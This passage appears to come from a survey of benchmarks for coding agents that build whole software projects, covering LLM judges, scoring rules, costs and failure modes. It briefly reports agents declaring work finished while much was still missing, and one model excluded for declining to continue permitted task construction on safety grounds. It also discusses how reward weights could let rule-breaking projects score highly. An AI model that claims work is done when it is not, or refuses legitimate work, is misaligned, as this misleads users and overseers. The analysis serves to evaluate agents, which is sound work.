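
For the 2026 version, the researchers trained a smaller version of Qwen3-Coder on examples of grading to create PRDJudge. Its grades matched people's on 91.75% of checks for agents whose projects had appeared in its training and 92.69% for new agents, so it doesn't seem to depend on having learned particular agents' habits. People agreed with one another on 95.83% of checks, three to four points above PRDJudge's agreement with them.

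Training may not account for the whole improvement, because the procedure also changed. EvalAgent's instructions covered a whole project and required one report on all its checks. PRDJudge's instructions cover a single check, so a mistake on one check has less opportunity to affect the others.

PRDJudge also gave identical scores in all three of its runs on 94.19% of checks. Without special training, the figure was 93.07% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 91.22% for GPT-5.2 and 70.92% for the small model that PRDJudge started from. The training mainly made a small model as consistent as a large one, but it also made the model more efficient. On one check of a project's documentation, both versions correctly gave two points, but the untrained one exchanged 347 messages with its tools, mostly by repeating the command to finish, while PRDJudge exchanged nine.

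A consistent judge can still be wrong in the same way every time. At about 92% agreement, PRDJudge and a person would differ on about two of a project's 25 checks. Over 50 projects, these errors mostly cancel out if the judge is too harsh about as often as it is too generous, but not if it is more generous to one agent's style of program. In one example, GPT-5.2 took a point off a working import feature because the printed text didn't match the expected text exactly, although a human grader gave it full marks. A judge like that would give higher scores to agents that happen to use the expected wording. Counting harsh and generous errors separately for each agent could reveal this kind of bias, which an overall agreement rate can't.

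### When the agent has chosen its own interfaces

In free development, the original commands would fail on almost every project, so the judge has to read the agent's code, rewrite the checks to fit it, run them and score the results.

In the epidemic task, an agent might write a function `simulate(beta, gamma)` in `epidemic.py` instead of the expected `SIRModel` class. (These names are invented for the example.) To run the R0 check, the judge then has to find the function, recognise `beta` and `gamma` as the rates of infection and recovery, and supply the default values that the check assumes. If the judge swaps the two rates, the correct program returns 2 instead of 0.5 and loses a point.

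The judge can also score a project too high. Because it reads the code before rewriting the check, it may test for what the code does rather than what the PRD requires. If the function never prints R0, for example, the judge could calculate R0 from the function's other results and give full marks for a feature that a user couldn't find.

In the 2025 version of the paper, the variance between the agents' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.028 in the main mode and 0.011 in free development. These correspond to standard deviations of about 17 and 10 percentage points. The agents ranked in roughly the same order in both modes.

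Fu and colleagues conclude that PRDBench can evaluate agents in both modes. But random errors by the judge would produce the same pattern. Suppose that each check simply passes or fails, that an agent's true pass rate is p, and that the judge reverses a fraction e of the results at random. The observed pass rate is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If the judge's error rate e is below one half, agents with higher true pass rates still get higher scores, but the variance of the scores is multiplied by (1 − 2e)². An error rate of about 0.19 would reduce the variance from 0.028 to 0.011. A true pass rate of 56% would then appear as 54%, and one of 14% would appear as 28%. A judge that got almost one check in five wrong could therefore account for the whole change, even if the agents' projects were as good as before.

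The agents' real performance may also have become more equal. Weak agents may have lost many points in the main mode by getting names wrong, which free development doesn't penalise. Strong agents may have lost the benefit of reading the checks in advance. The experiment can't separate these explanations from judge error, because it changed what the agent read, who chose the interfaces and how the judge worked all at once. The agreement figures for the first judge don't help either, because the annotators and the judge applied the original criteria scheme and nobody tested how well the judge rewrote a check.

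The same problem affects individual scores. When a rewritten check fails, the report shows a zero whether the fault is in the agent's code or the judge's new command. Fu and colleagues therefore prefer fixed interfaces, even though these reveal part of the design. In the 2026 version, they warn that having the same judge adapt the checks and score the project adds complexity and possible noise, and they offer the free-development instructions only as a starting point for further research.

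A designer could measure the noise in the judge's scores by renaming the scaffold's functions, rearranging its menus and submitting it for grading in free development. The scaffold already passes most of its checks, so any points it lost after these changes would be the judge's error. Adding known faults to the renamed version would show whether the judge also scores too generously.

### How RepoCraft matches tests to unfamiliar code

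RepoCraft, by Luo and colleagues, also grades projects whose interfaces the tests weren't written for, but it divides the work into three steps. Each of the 1,052 tasks pairs a test from one of the original projects with a description of the feature it covers. A model, o3-mini, first searches the agent's project for functions or classes that might provide the feature. It then votes in two rounds on whether the code it found does what the description says. Finally, it adapts the original test to that code and runs the test.

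The last step may require more than a change of names. In scikit-learn, the `Ridge` class fits a line to data and has a setting, `alpha`, that penalises large coefficients. One project that ZeroRepo generated has a `PolynomialRegressor` class with the settings `degree` and `regularization_lambda`. To run a `Ridge` test on it, the grader would have to set `degree` to 1 and pass the value of `alpha` as `regularization_lambda`. If the two classes scale the penalty differently, their results will differ even though both methods are valid.

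RepoCraft reports the result of the vote separately from the result of the test, which helps to show where projects lose marks:

| Project | Feature confirmed by vote | Test passed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written originals | 92.0% | 81.0% |
| ZeroRepo with o3-mini | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.5% | 33.9% |

The original projects contain every feature and pass their own tests, so the 19% they lose is almost certainly due to grading errors. They lose about 8 points before the adapted test runs and another 11 when it runs. PRDBench has no comparable figure for free development.

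Dividing the other scores by 81% probably wouldn't correct them, because the grader seems to make mistakes at different rates on different projects. Among features confirmed by vote, about 93% of ZeroRepo's passed the test, compared with 88% of the originals'. The generated code is unlikely to be more correct than scikit-learn or Django. The tests may have been easier to adapt to it because the generated projects are much smaller, or the adapted tests may have been too lenient.

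The o3-mini grader seems somewhat more lenient than human graders. People gave ZeroRepo 62.0% and Claude Code 33.0%, while o3-mini gave them 69.8% and 36.2%. The difference between o3-mini and people was larger for ZeroRepo, whose code o3-mini had also written. ZeroRepo led with every grader, by 29 points with people and by 23 to 34 points with three different models. Luo and colleagues also report high correlations between o3-mini's and people's judgments of which features a project covers and how many are new, but these don't measure agreement on whether the code passes its tests.

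### Combining tests with a code review

Tests can't detect every broken rule. For example, a project may print the right answers while using a library that the requirements forbid. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines tests with a review of the source code. The tests run on an online judge, a server (not a model) that compiles a program, runs it on hidden tests within time and memory limits, and returns a verdict. Universities and programming contests have long used such servers.

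The researchers began with about 2,800 problems from a server for computer science students. They kept about 100 that required project-level work, then chose 20 with clear specifications and good tests. The tasks include interpreters for small programming languages, a bookstore system and a train-ticket system, mostly in C++.

Only five of the 20 tasks start from an empty project, while the other 15 supply part of the code. The human solution listed in the paper has a single file for 12 tasks, so many of the tasks require little of the design work that a larger project does.

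The score for the tests is the weighted share that the program passes, which lets a designer count important tests more heavily. The final score is

final score = 0.8 × test score + 0.2 × review score

The submission limit ranges from two to 18, depending on the task, and an agent's best final score counts. The agent sees the verdict after each submission.

The review combines simple scripts with a model's judgement. One script checks that the train-ticket project doesn't use C++'s ready-made data structures, since students are supposed to write their own. In the bookstore task, the main data must not stay permanently in memory. A keyword search can't check this, so a model reads the code instead. The model also scores how readable each project is.

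The model agreed with people on 85.2% of the yes-or-no decisions about broken rules. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.710, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These figures imply that the model and people would have agreed on about half of the decisions by chance.

The table gives results for eight of the 16 combinations of harness and model. Each made one attempt per task, and stronger models have appeared since.

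| Harness and model | Tests | Review | Final score | Final score, five tasks from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 76.7 | 82.3 | 77.9 | 72.0 |
| Cursor, Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5 | 86.5 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| Augment, GPT-5 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 58.8 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8 | 89.3 | 68.9 | 59.3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Pro | 64.8 | 83.8 | 68.6 | 47.3 |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.6 | 52.0 | 81.8 | 58.0 | 48.3 |
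| GitHub Copilot, Gemini 3 Pro | 53.5 | 62.5 | 55.3 | 44.3 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek V3.2 | 46.3 | 66.3 | 50.3 | 44.7 |

The review changes some of the rankings. Gemini CLI scored slightly higher than Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the tests but slightly lower overall. On the five tasks that start from scratch, Gemini CLI scored 35.5 on the tests and 94.2 on the review, the highest review score of all 16 combinations. The review raised its final score to 47.3, which makes its projects look more complete than they were.

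The weights also do little to discourage cheating, even though cheating was one of the reasons for the review. A project that passes every test by breaking the rules and scores zero on the review still gets 80 points, more than the best agent averaged. Disqualifying the project would deter cheating more, and Zero2Repo's designers made sure that the prohibited shortcuts they tried would score zero. The agents in ProjDevBench also had full internet access, and none of the listed review rules checks for copied solutions.

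The verdicts provide more information than a simple pass or fail:

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The program passed | 27.38% |
| Wrong answer | It ran but gave incorrect output | 41.86% |
| Time limit exceeded | It was too slow | 13.91% |
| Runtime error | It crashed | 7.01% |
| Compile error | The code didn't build | 4.52% |
| Memory leak | It didn't release memory it had reserved | 3.51% |
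| Memory limit exceeded | It used too much memory | 1.36% |
| Other | | 0.45% |

A time limit can reveal an inefficient algorithm in a program that gives the right answers. In a task about managing a programming contest, agents re-sorted the whole list of teams after every change to the results, although each change affects only part of the ranking. Their programs would have passed a test with a short list and no time limit.

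The 27.38% is the share of submissions that were accepted. An agent that succeeds on its fifth submission after four failures has completed its task, but only 20% of its submissions were accepted. Lu and colleagues recorded 1,768 submissions, or between five and six for each attempt at a task, so the share of tasks that agents eventually completed could be much higher. A submission judged a "wrong answer" can also earn most of the points for its tests.

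### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

The test pass rate is the share of tests that a project passes, averaged over tasks. The solve rate is the share of tasks on which every test passes. Yang and colleagues rank agents on Zero2Repo by solve rate, but they also publish the share of hidden tests passed in each run. The last column of this table shows the average of those shares, with every run that lacks a complete test result counted as zero.

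| Model and harness | Tasks solved, of 17 | Solve rate | Test pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 15 | 88.2% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 14 | 82.4% | 99.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 12 | 70.6% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 11 | 64.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenCode | 9 | 52.9% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 9 | 52.9% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Max, OpenCode | 6 | 35.3% | 35.3% |
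| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 5 | 29.4% | 89.5% |

Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code left more than a third of the tasks unsolved but passed about 99.5% of the tests. The top four combinations of model and coding tool differ by up to 23.5 points in the share of tasks solved, but by less than half a point in test pass rate. In OpenCode, Claude Opus 5.5 solved two more tasks than GPT-6 Astra but had a very slightly lower test pass rate.

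Further down, two models with the same solve rate differed widely in the share of tests they passed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each solved nine tasks, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 92.8% of the tests on every task, while GPT-6 Sol passed fewer than half on two of the tasks it didn't solve.

Qwen3.8 Max solved one more task than Kimi K3, but its test pass rate is less than half as high because its other 11 runs never reached the tests and count as zero. If the average covered only the projects that were tested, its pass rate would be 100%. Anyone who reports a test pass rate therefore has to state how they count projects that were never tested.

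Small error rates add up over a long list of requirements. If an agent meets each of n independent requirements with probability p, it meets all of them with probability pⁿ. With 100 requirements at 99% each, the chance of meeting them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% it is about 90%, and at 95% it is less than 1%. Raising the test pass rate from 99% to 99.9% can therefore raise the solve rate by more than 50 points, so an agent can appear to improve suddenly when it has only removed its last few errors.

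One misunderstood requirement often causes several tests to fail, so the tests are not independent. The Zero2Repo tasks for which Yang and colleagues give totals have between 169 and 507 tests. If a task had 300 independent tests and an agent had a 99.5% chance of passing each one, it would solve the task only 22% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code solved 65% of the tasks, so its errors must have been concentrated in a few of them. The tasks average about eight feature points each. If an agent got each of eight independent features completely right 95% of the time, it would also solve roughly 65% of tasks.

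Solve rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare because an agent must pass every test to solve a task, and the number of tests varies. A typical task has 38 tests in E2E-SWE and 770 in ProgramBench. If tests were independent and an agent had a 99% chance of passing each one, it would solve 68% of tasks with 38 tests and about 0.04% of tasks with 770. Errors cluster, so the real difference is smaller, but an agent still has many more ways to miss a perfect result on ProgramBench.

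An unreliable grader makes an all-or-nothing rule worse. If PRDJudge's disagreements with people were independent, its scores would match a person's on all 25 checks in only about 12% of projects, so most decisions about whether a project was perfect would involve at least one disputed score. PRDBench can average its results so that some errors cancel out, but a solve rate needs a grader that almost never makes a mistake, which in practice means ordinary test programs.

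The solve rate is a useful measure for someone who wants to use the software without checking it. In one Zero2Repo task, GPT-6 Astra in Codex had to write a program that reads and writes YAML, a common configuration format, and it passed 505 of the 507 tests. A company that installed the program without checking it might not discover the remaining faults until they damaged a file, but a programmer who planned to review and finish the code could reasonably consider it almost done.

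That programmer would learn more from the test pass rate, as would a researcher who compares weak agents or tests a small change to a harness. If no agent solves any tasks, the researcher can't use the solve rate to compare them. But the test pass rate gives the most weight to the features with the most tests. A parser with 300 tests of number formats and three of error messages could get 99% without producing any correct error messages. ProjDevBench's weights can reduce this problem, as long as the designer knows which features matter most to users.

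PRDBench's middle score separates programs that run but give a wrong answer from programs that don't run at all, which helps a developer decide what to fix. A wrong answer is of little use to a user, so anyone publishing a score should disclose if it counts wrong answers as half a success.

Designers can also use these tasks to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the reward for each. Yang and colleagues point out that an all-or-nothing reward gives the same score to a project that misses one rule and a session that ends without a submission. The agent needs to cover the requirements better to fix the first problem and to finish its work to fix the second. They suggest separate diagnostic rewards for the two problems, even if the benchmark continues to count only complete solutions.

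## Scores since October 2025 and how agents fail

In October 2025, the best agent on PRDBench scored 56.23%. A year later, the best agent on Zero2Repo passed every test on 15 of 17 projects. Agents improved a great deal, but you can't tell how much from these scores, because PRDBench averages over individual checks and Zero2Repo counts only projects that pass every test.

### Results by date

The table gives the best result from each set of published scores. Only rows for the same benchmark can be compared, and only roughly.

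| Published | Benchmark | Best result | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | PRDBench | 56.23% (GPT-5 in Codex) | Average score on the checks, first round |
| December 2025 | NL2Repo-Bench | 40.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code) | Share of tests passed |
| May 2026 | PRDBench, second version | 69.19% | Average score on the checks, first round |
| Mid-2026 | NL2Repo-Bench | 69.7% (Claude Opus 4.8) | Share of tests passed |
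| October 2026 | Zero2Repo | 88.2% (GPT-6 Astra in Codex) | Share of projects that passed every test |

PRDBench's best score rose by 13 points between its two versions. Fu and colleagues tested newer models in the second version, but they also trained a new judge and made small changes to the checks, so better agents may not account for the whole rise. The models in the second version, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, now have successors.

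In the original results on NL2Repo-Bench, scores ranged from 13.8% to 40.2%, and no agent completed more than five of the 104 libraries. Claude Sonnet 4, the only agent to complete five, ranked fourth on the share of tests passed. By mid-2026, DeepSeek was reporting 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 54.2% for its own DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and 48.9% for GLM-5.2. An earlier preview of DeepSeek's model had scored 39.4%. A company's figures for its own product deserve some caution, although these put a competitor well ahead. DeepSeek's figures don't include how many libraries each model completed. That number may still be low, as it was for most of the models tested in E2E-SWE.

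*NL2Repo-Pro* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger successor to the benchmark, came out in November 2026. Its 150 tasks come from libraries in five programming languages, with a median length of 74,000 lines.

Zero2Repo's results are the most recent and most detailed of the three. The next table sorts all 306 runs by outcome, with 17 runs in each row. A run has no complete result if the agent never submitted a project or the tests did not finish.

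| Model and harness | Solved | Failed, at least 90% of tests passed | Failed, under 90% passed | No complete result | Total time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4h 13m | $80.57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 14 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9h 35m | $195.69 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5h 18m | $80.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 11 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10h 14m | $178.33 |
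| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Code | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 6h 20m | $58.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenCode | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5h 7m | $71.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 9 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3h 45m | $16.48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, OpenCode | 9 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 13h 25m | $85.41 |
| Grok 4.7, Cursor | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 15h 20m | $78.99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenCode | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4h 13m | $3.36 |
| GPT-6 Sol, OpenCode | 6 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 5h 5m | $15.06 |
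| Qwen3.8 Max, OpenCode | 6 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 29h 21m | $25.74 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 5 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 13h 35m | $84.59 |
| GLM-5.3, OpenCode | 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 21h 29m | $13.43 |
| Hy4 Preview, OpenCode | 4 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 22h 10m | $24.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenCode | 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 16h 40m | $75.38 |
| Step 5 Preview, OpenCode | 1 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 15h 55m | $18.53 |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo, OpenCode | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 11h 0m | $6.87 |

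Of the 306 runs, 172 failed. The tests gave no complete result for 51 of the failures, and 95 of the other 121 passed at least 90% of their tests. The top six combinations of model and harness failed 31 times, and each of those projects passed more than 90% of its tests. Three models near the bottom of the table, Qwen3.8 Max, Step 5 Preview and Hy4 Preview, account for 33 of the 51 runs without a complete result.

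Yang and colleagues left out Claude Fable 5.1, a strong model, because it sometimes declined to continue on safety grounds while they were constructing the tasks.

### What a run costs

GPT-6 Astra in Codex averaged 15 minutes and $4.74 per Zero2Repo project, while Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode averaged 34 minutes and $11.51. Agents that cost more did not reliably complete more projects. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved seven tasks at about 20 cents per attempt, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost more than 20 times as much and solved two.

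Dividing the total cost by the number of solved tasks gives $5.37 per complete project for GPT-6 Astra in Codex and $0.48 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. However, a customer who has no acceptance tests can't tell which seven of DeepSeek's 17 projects are complete, and finding out could easily cost more than the difference in price. The cost figures are approximate for Qwen3.8 Max and three other models, because their published totals don't match the sums of the costs for each task.

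A coding agent can read as many tokens when repairing a project as when building it. In the 2026 version of PRDBench, Claude Code read an average of 6.5 million tokens while it wrote about 2,700 lines, then 6.7 million more while it changed about 200 of them. An agent normally rereads the conversation so far at every step, so the total depends more on the number of steps than on the size of the change.

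PRDBench's times and token counts for Gemini CLI and Qwen Code may be out of date. They are identical to two decimal places in both versions of the paper, although the line counts differ. Fu and colleagues probably carried them over from the older runs.

### Repairing a project from the judge's report

In PRDBench, an agent builds a project in the development round, then revises it in the debug round using the judge's report. The judge scores the project after each round. The table shows the results from 2025. A minimal agent is a model in a simple harness that Fu and colleagues wrote, which lets it edit files and run commands.

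| Agent | Development | Debug | Change | Lines changed per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 55.81% | 60.15% | +4.34 | 774 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, minimal | 45.50% | 49.07% | +3.57 | 286 |
| Qwen3-Coder, minimal | 37.60% | 46.98% | +9.38 | 918 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimal | 14.27% | 15.99% | +1.72 | 1,579 |
| GPT-5, Codex | 56.23% | 50.24% | −5.99 | 101 |
| Qwen3-Coder, Qwen Code | 39.59% | 35.69% | −3.90 | 31 |
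| Claude 4 and 3.7, Claude Code | 36.60% | 45.53% | +8.93 | 113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini CLI | 16.35% | 21.59% | +5.24 | 546 |

(The changes here are the differences between the two scores. The paper prints −6.99 for Codex and +5.16 for Gemini CLI.)

The largest of these gains was under ten points, even though the agent could see in the report which checks had failed. The results varied more in the 2026 version. Claude Code gained 13.60 points, while the minimal agent with Claude 4.5 lost 12.79, equivalent to about 160 of the benchmark's 1,258 checks.

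Fu and colleagues relate the difference to how much an agent rewrites. They argue that commercial harnesses such as Claude Code tend to make small, incremental changes that keep the codebase intact, whereas some minimal agents restructure the whole project. The line counts for these two agents fit that explanation. Claude Code changed about 207 lines per project, while Claude 4.5 changed about 1,247, two-fifths of the code it had written in the first round.

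Other agents don't fit this pattern. Kimi K2, also in the minimal harness, changed 1,254 lines per project and gained 15.65 points, more than Claude Code did. In 2025, all five agents that changed more than 250 lines improved. Codex and Qwen Code, the only two that got worse, changed the fewest lines.

Which lines an agent changes may matter more than how many. Fu and colleagues attributed the Codex result to interfaces that became inconsistent during the repair, and changing one line can cause that. In the epidemic task, for example, a check creates an `SIRModel` without arguments. If an agent corrected a wrong result by making the infection rate a required argument, that check and every other check that creates the model without arguments would fail.

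An agent in PRDBench's main mode could catch such a mistake, because it has the checks and can rerun most of them before it finishes. Fu and colleagues could show whether agents do this by publishing how many failed checks each agent fixed and how many passing checks it broke. An agent with a net loss of 160 checks might have broken 160 and fixed none, or broken 300 and fixed 140. In the second case, the agent can evidently fix faults and mainly needs to retest its work.

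Mistakes by the judge may also cause some of the damage. If the judge's report lists a working feature as broken, an agent that follows the report will change correct code.

### Broken imports and mismatched names

Two common failures in *NL2Repo-Bench* were import errors and function signatures or class attributes that differed from those in the tests. The paper doesn't give counts for either.

An import error usually shows up as a block of failures, because all the tests in a file fail if the file can't load. The researchers adjusted the grading so that the remaining test files still ran. Otherwise, a few import errors could have reduced a whole project's score to zero.

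A small fault can therefore cause a very low score. On Zero2Repo's Git Orbulk task, which asks for a program that stores large files under version control, GPT-6 Sol passed 96% of the tests in OpenCode but only 30% (150 of 498) in Codex. One fault that blocks many tests would explain that gap more easily than two-thirds of the features being missing, though only the test logs could confirm it.

Long sessions may cause some of the mismatches. An NL2Repo-Bench session can contain 18,800 tokens of requirements, 10,000 to 50,000 tokens of code and about 90,000 tokens of conversation. The total is roughly 119,000 to 159,000 tokens, but some of the models could process only 128,000 at once. When the oldest part drops out, the agent may call a function with arguments that don't match the definition it wrote earlier.

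*NL2Repo-Bench* attributes the Claude models' lead partly to their context windows of up to a million tokens. The effect of a larger window is hard to separate from that of general programming skill, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored higher than Kimi K2 despite having, according to the paper, a smaller window.

### Stopping early and running out of time

Some agents stop while much of the project is still missing. *NL2Repo-Bench* counts a session as an early stop if the agent declares the work finished in fewer than 100 turns, and as unfinished if it never makes that declaration. Qwen3-Thinking stopped early on 49.0% of the tasks and left another 46.2% unfinished. GPT-5 stopped early on 13.4%, but its failures were mostly unfinished sessions, often because it was waiting for a user who wasn't there. Claude Sonnet 4 never stopped early and left only 1.9% unfinished. The 100-turn threshold is crude,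 since an efficient agent might complete a small library in fewer turns.

The researchers suspect that Qwen3-Thinking judged its code correct by reasoning about it instead of running it. They also compared the order in which agents used their tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to alternate between editing and testing. Some weaker models made several edits in a row without running anything, and others spent many turns listing folders and reading files without changing them.

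A year later, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol submitted a project in all 68 of their Zero2Repo runs, so they apparently didn't share GPT-5's tendency to wait. The instructions may have helped by stating that ending the session doesn't count as a submission. Even so, 19 runs by other models ended without a submission.

Another 28 runs reached the two-hour limit, three stopped because the model's reasoning reached a token limit, and in the last one something interrupted the hidden tests. A zero from any of these 51 runs doesn't measure the quality of the code.

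### Near misses

Of the 121 failed projects with a complete test result, 80 passed at least 95% of their tests, including 23 that passed at least 99%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 failed only narrowly. Their worst project across both harnesses passed 94.4% of its tests.

These two models did not fail because they ran out of time. GPT-6 Astra typically submitted with well over an hour left, and Yang and colleagues point out that the specification states the behaviour the tests check. An agent could use the remaining time to reread the requirements and write a test for each. In both the near misses at the top of the table and the early stops at the bottom, the agent submits before it has checked everything.

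The agents differed in which tasks they failed. No combination of model and harness solved NAVFILTER, a set of navigation filters written in C, but every other task was solved by at least one. Only GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved prosecheck, which detects patterns in prose, and only two combinations solved Optlyn. Three other tasks were each solved by three combinations, but not the same three each time.

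*NL2Repo-Pro* argues that a single verdict on the whole task overlooks the parts that work, while a test pass rate can overstate how much of a library works. Its tasks therefore specify each feature separately and arrange the features in layers by dependency. If an agent failed 5% of the tests, results in this form could show whether the failures concern one rarely used option or a feature that many others need.

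### How much the harness matters

*NL2Repo-Bench* and Zero2Repo seem to disagree about how much the harness matters. *NL2Repo-Bench* concludes that results depend mainly on the model, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.2% in Claude Code, 39.9% in OpenHands and 39.2% in Cursor. Zero2Repo tested four models in two harnesses, and three of them each solved three more tasks in one harness than in the other.

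| Model | Harnesses | Tasks solved, of 17 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex / OpenCode | 15 / 12 | 99.8% / 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code / OpenCode | 11 / 14 | 99.5% / 99.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code / OpenCode | 10 / 9 | 99.3% / 99.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex / OpenCode | 9 / 6 | 91.2% / 93.9% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. By the share of tests passed, the harness made almost no difference to three of the four models on Zero2Repo, just as on NL2Repo-Bench. The exception, GPT-6 Sol, solved more tasks in Codex but passed fewer tests there, because two of its projects scored very low. For the other three models, a few failed tests often decided whether a task counted as solved. On NL2Repo-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only three or four of 104 libraries in any harness, so the number completed could not vary much between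 harnesses.

Chance could explain the remaining differences. Claude Opus 5.5's results differ on three tasks, all solved only in OpenCode, and GPT-6 Sol's differ on three, all solved only in Codex. If the harness made no difference, three such tasks would all favor the same harness a quarter of the time. Models also did not consistently do better in their own company's harness. Both OpenAI models solved more tasks in OpenAI's Codex, but Claude Opus 5.5 solved fewer in Anthropic's Claude Code.

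Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly equal average scores in Claude Code and OpenHands on NL2Repo-Bench, but its scores differed more within some categories. On the ten web-development libraries, it scored 56.9% in Claude Code and 37.3% in OpenHands. On the 24 system tools, it scored 43.6% in Claude Code and 50.3% in OpenHands. These gaps may also be due to chance because each category has so few libraries, but each harness may be better at some kinds of project.

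PRDBench's results from 2025 suggest that the choice of harness affects repairs more than initial development. Fu and colleagues ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder in both the minimal harness and a commercial one. In the development round, each model's two scores were within 2.1 points of each other. After the debug round, the gap was 9.9 points for GPT-5, 5.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.3 for Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder scored higher in the minimal harness, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher in Gemini CLI.

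### Failing to build or failing to match

The overall score can't show whether an agent failed to build a feature or built it in a form the test doesn't accept, but the results for individual tests often can.

If whole files of tests fail with import errors, a reader can add the expected names to a copy of the project and rerun the tests to see whether the code otherwise works. Suppose an agent writes a working parser for Tomlparse but calls its main function `parse` instead of `loads`. Nearly all of the 302 tests would fail, but adding the line `loads = parse` might make most of them pass. Whether the mismatch is the agent's fault depends on whether it could read the expected name, as it could in Zero2Repo's interface contract.

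When only a few tests fail, comparing several agents can help explain why. On the YAML task, GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in both harnesses each passed 505 of 507 tests. GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in both harnesses passed all 507, so every test can be passed. If the three projects that fell short failed the same two tests, the next step is to find the requirement behind them. If the PRD states it clearly, the agents overlooked it, but if the PRD allows two readings, they may have chosen the one that the tests reject.

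NAVFILTER is harder to judge because no agent solved it. The six best-ranked combinations of model and harness failed between four and 18 of its 320 tests. If they all failed the same four, there would be reason to suspect an unstated requirement. The reference implementation passes, but it comes from the original project and could satisfy a rule that nobody wrote down. If each combination failed different tests, the task is probably just difficult. Yang and colleagues have released the tests but not the per-test results for these runs, and they plan to analyse the individual failures for the next release.

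## What the scores leave out about software development

A perfect score on Zero2Repo would show that an agent can build a library or tool once, from a specification that states every tested behaviour. Most programmers instead add to code that other people wrote, learn gradually what a customer wants, and keep a program working for years after its first version. Several benchmarks from 2026 test agents under these conditions. Agents get low scores on them, but the condition being tested isn't always the main reason.

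### Adding to existing code

In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) built PACE-Bench from 43 pieces of development work at the online retailer Alibaba. Each task gives the agent a PRD and a large working codebase. The median change that developers accepted for these tasks added or deleted 1,465 lines in 15 files. A whole PRDBench scaffold is about the same size, with a median of 1,279 lines.

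The acceptance criteria, which the agent never sees, come from two lists made separately. One covers the behaviour that the PRD requires and is made without looking at any code, and the other covers what the accepted change altered, without guessing why. A further step compares the two lists, drops incidental edits and splits the rest into single requirements called Code Points. Business experts then revised or removed 56 of these, which left 750, or about 17 per task.

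The grader doesn't run any tests. A program first rejects Code Points where the agent's code clearly breaks an explicit rule. It then traces function calls to collect the new code and the places that connect it to the rest of the application. Claude Opus 4.8 reads this evidence and judges each condition. Fixed rules then turn its judgements into full, half or no credit. A task counts as fully delivered if its weighted score is at least 95 out of 100 and no Code Point is missing altogether.

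GPT-5.6 Sol fully delivered six of the 43 tasks (14.0%), the best result among 11 combinations of model and harness. It also delivered most of what the other tasks required, with an average score of 78.1. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged about 61, but DeepSeek fully delivered four tasks and Gemini only one.

Unfinished features and missing connections caused 72.0% of the lost credit. For example, an agent might write a handler for a new kind of request but never register it, so the application would never call it. Agents that build from scratch can make the same mistake, but they wrote all the code a new part has to connect to. In a company codebase, the agent has to find that code first, and in runs that lost credit, it often never opened a file it needed, according to the session logs.

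Human annotators agreed with the grader on 95.2% of the Code Points for one model's patches, but they could see each verdict and its evidence while they decided, which may have made them more likely to agree. The control experiments are more convincing. Empty patches, unrelated edits and patches for other tasks all scored zero, and code with the right names but empty function bodies scored 4 out of 100. The accepted patches scored 98.35. However, none of these controls tests whether the grader would detect code that reads well but crashes.

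Zero2Repo's best result was 88.2%, but the difference between that and 14.0% doesn't measure how much harder existing code makes a task. Almost everything else differs too:

| | Zero2Repo | PACE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | None | A company's codebase |
| Requirements | State every tested behaviour | Leave some behaviour to infer |
| Grader | Hidden tests | A model that reads the code |
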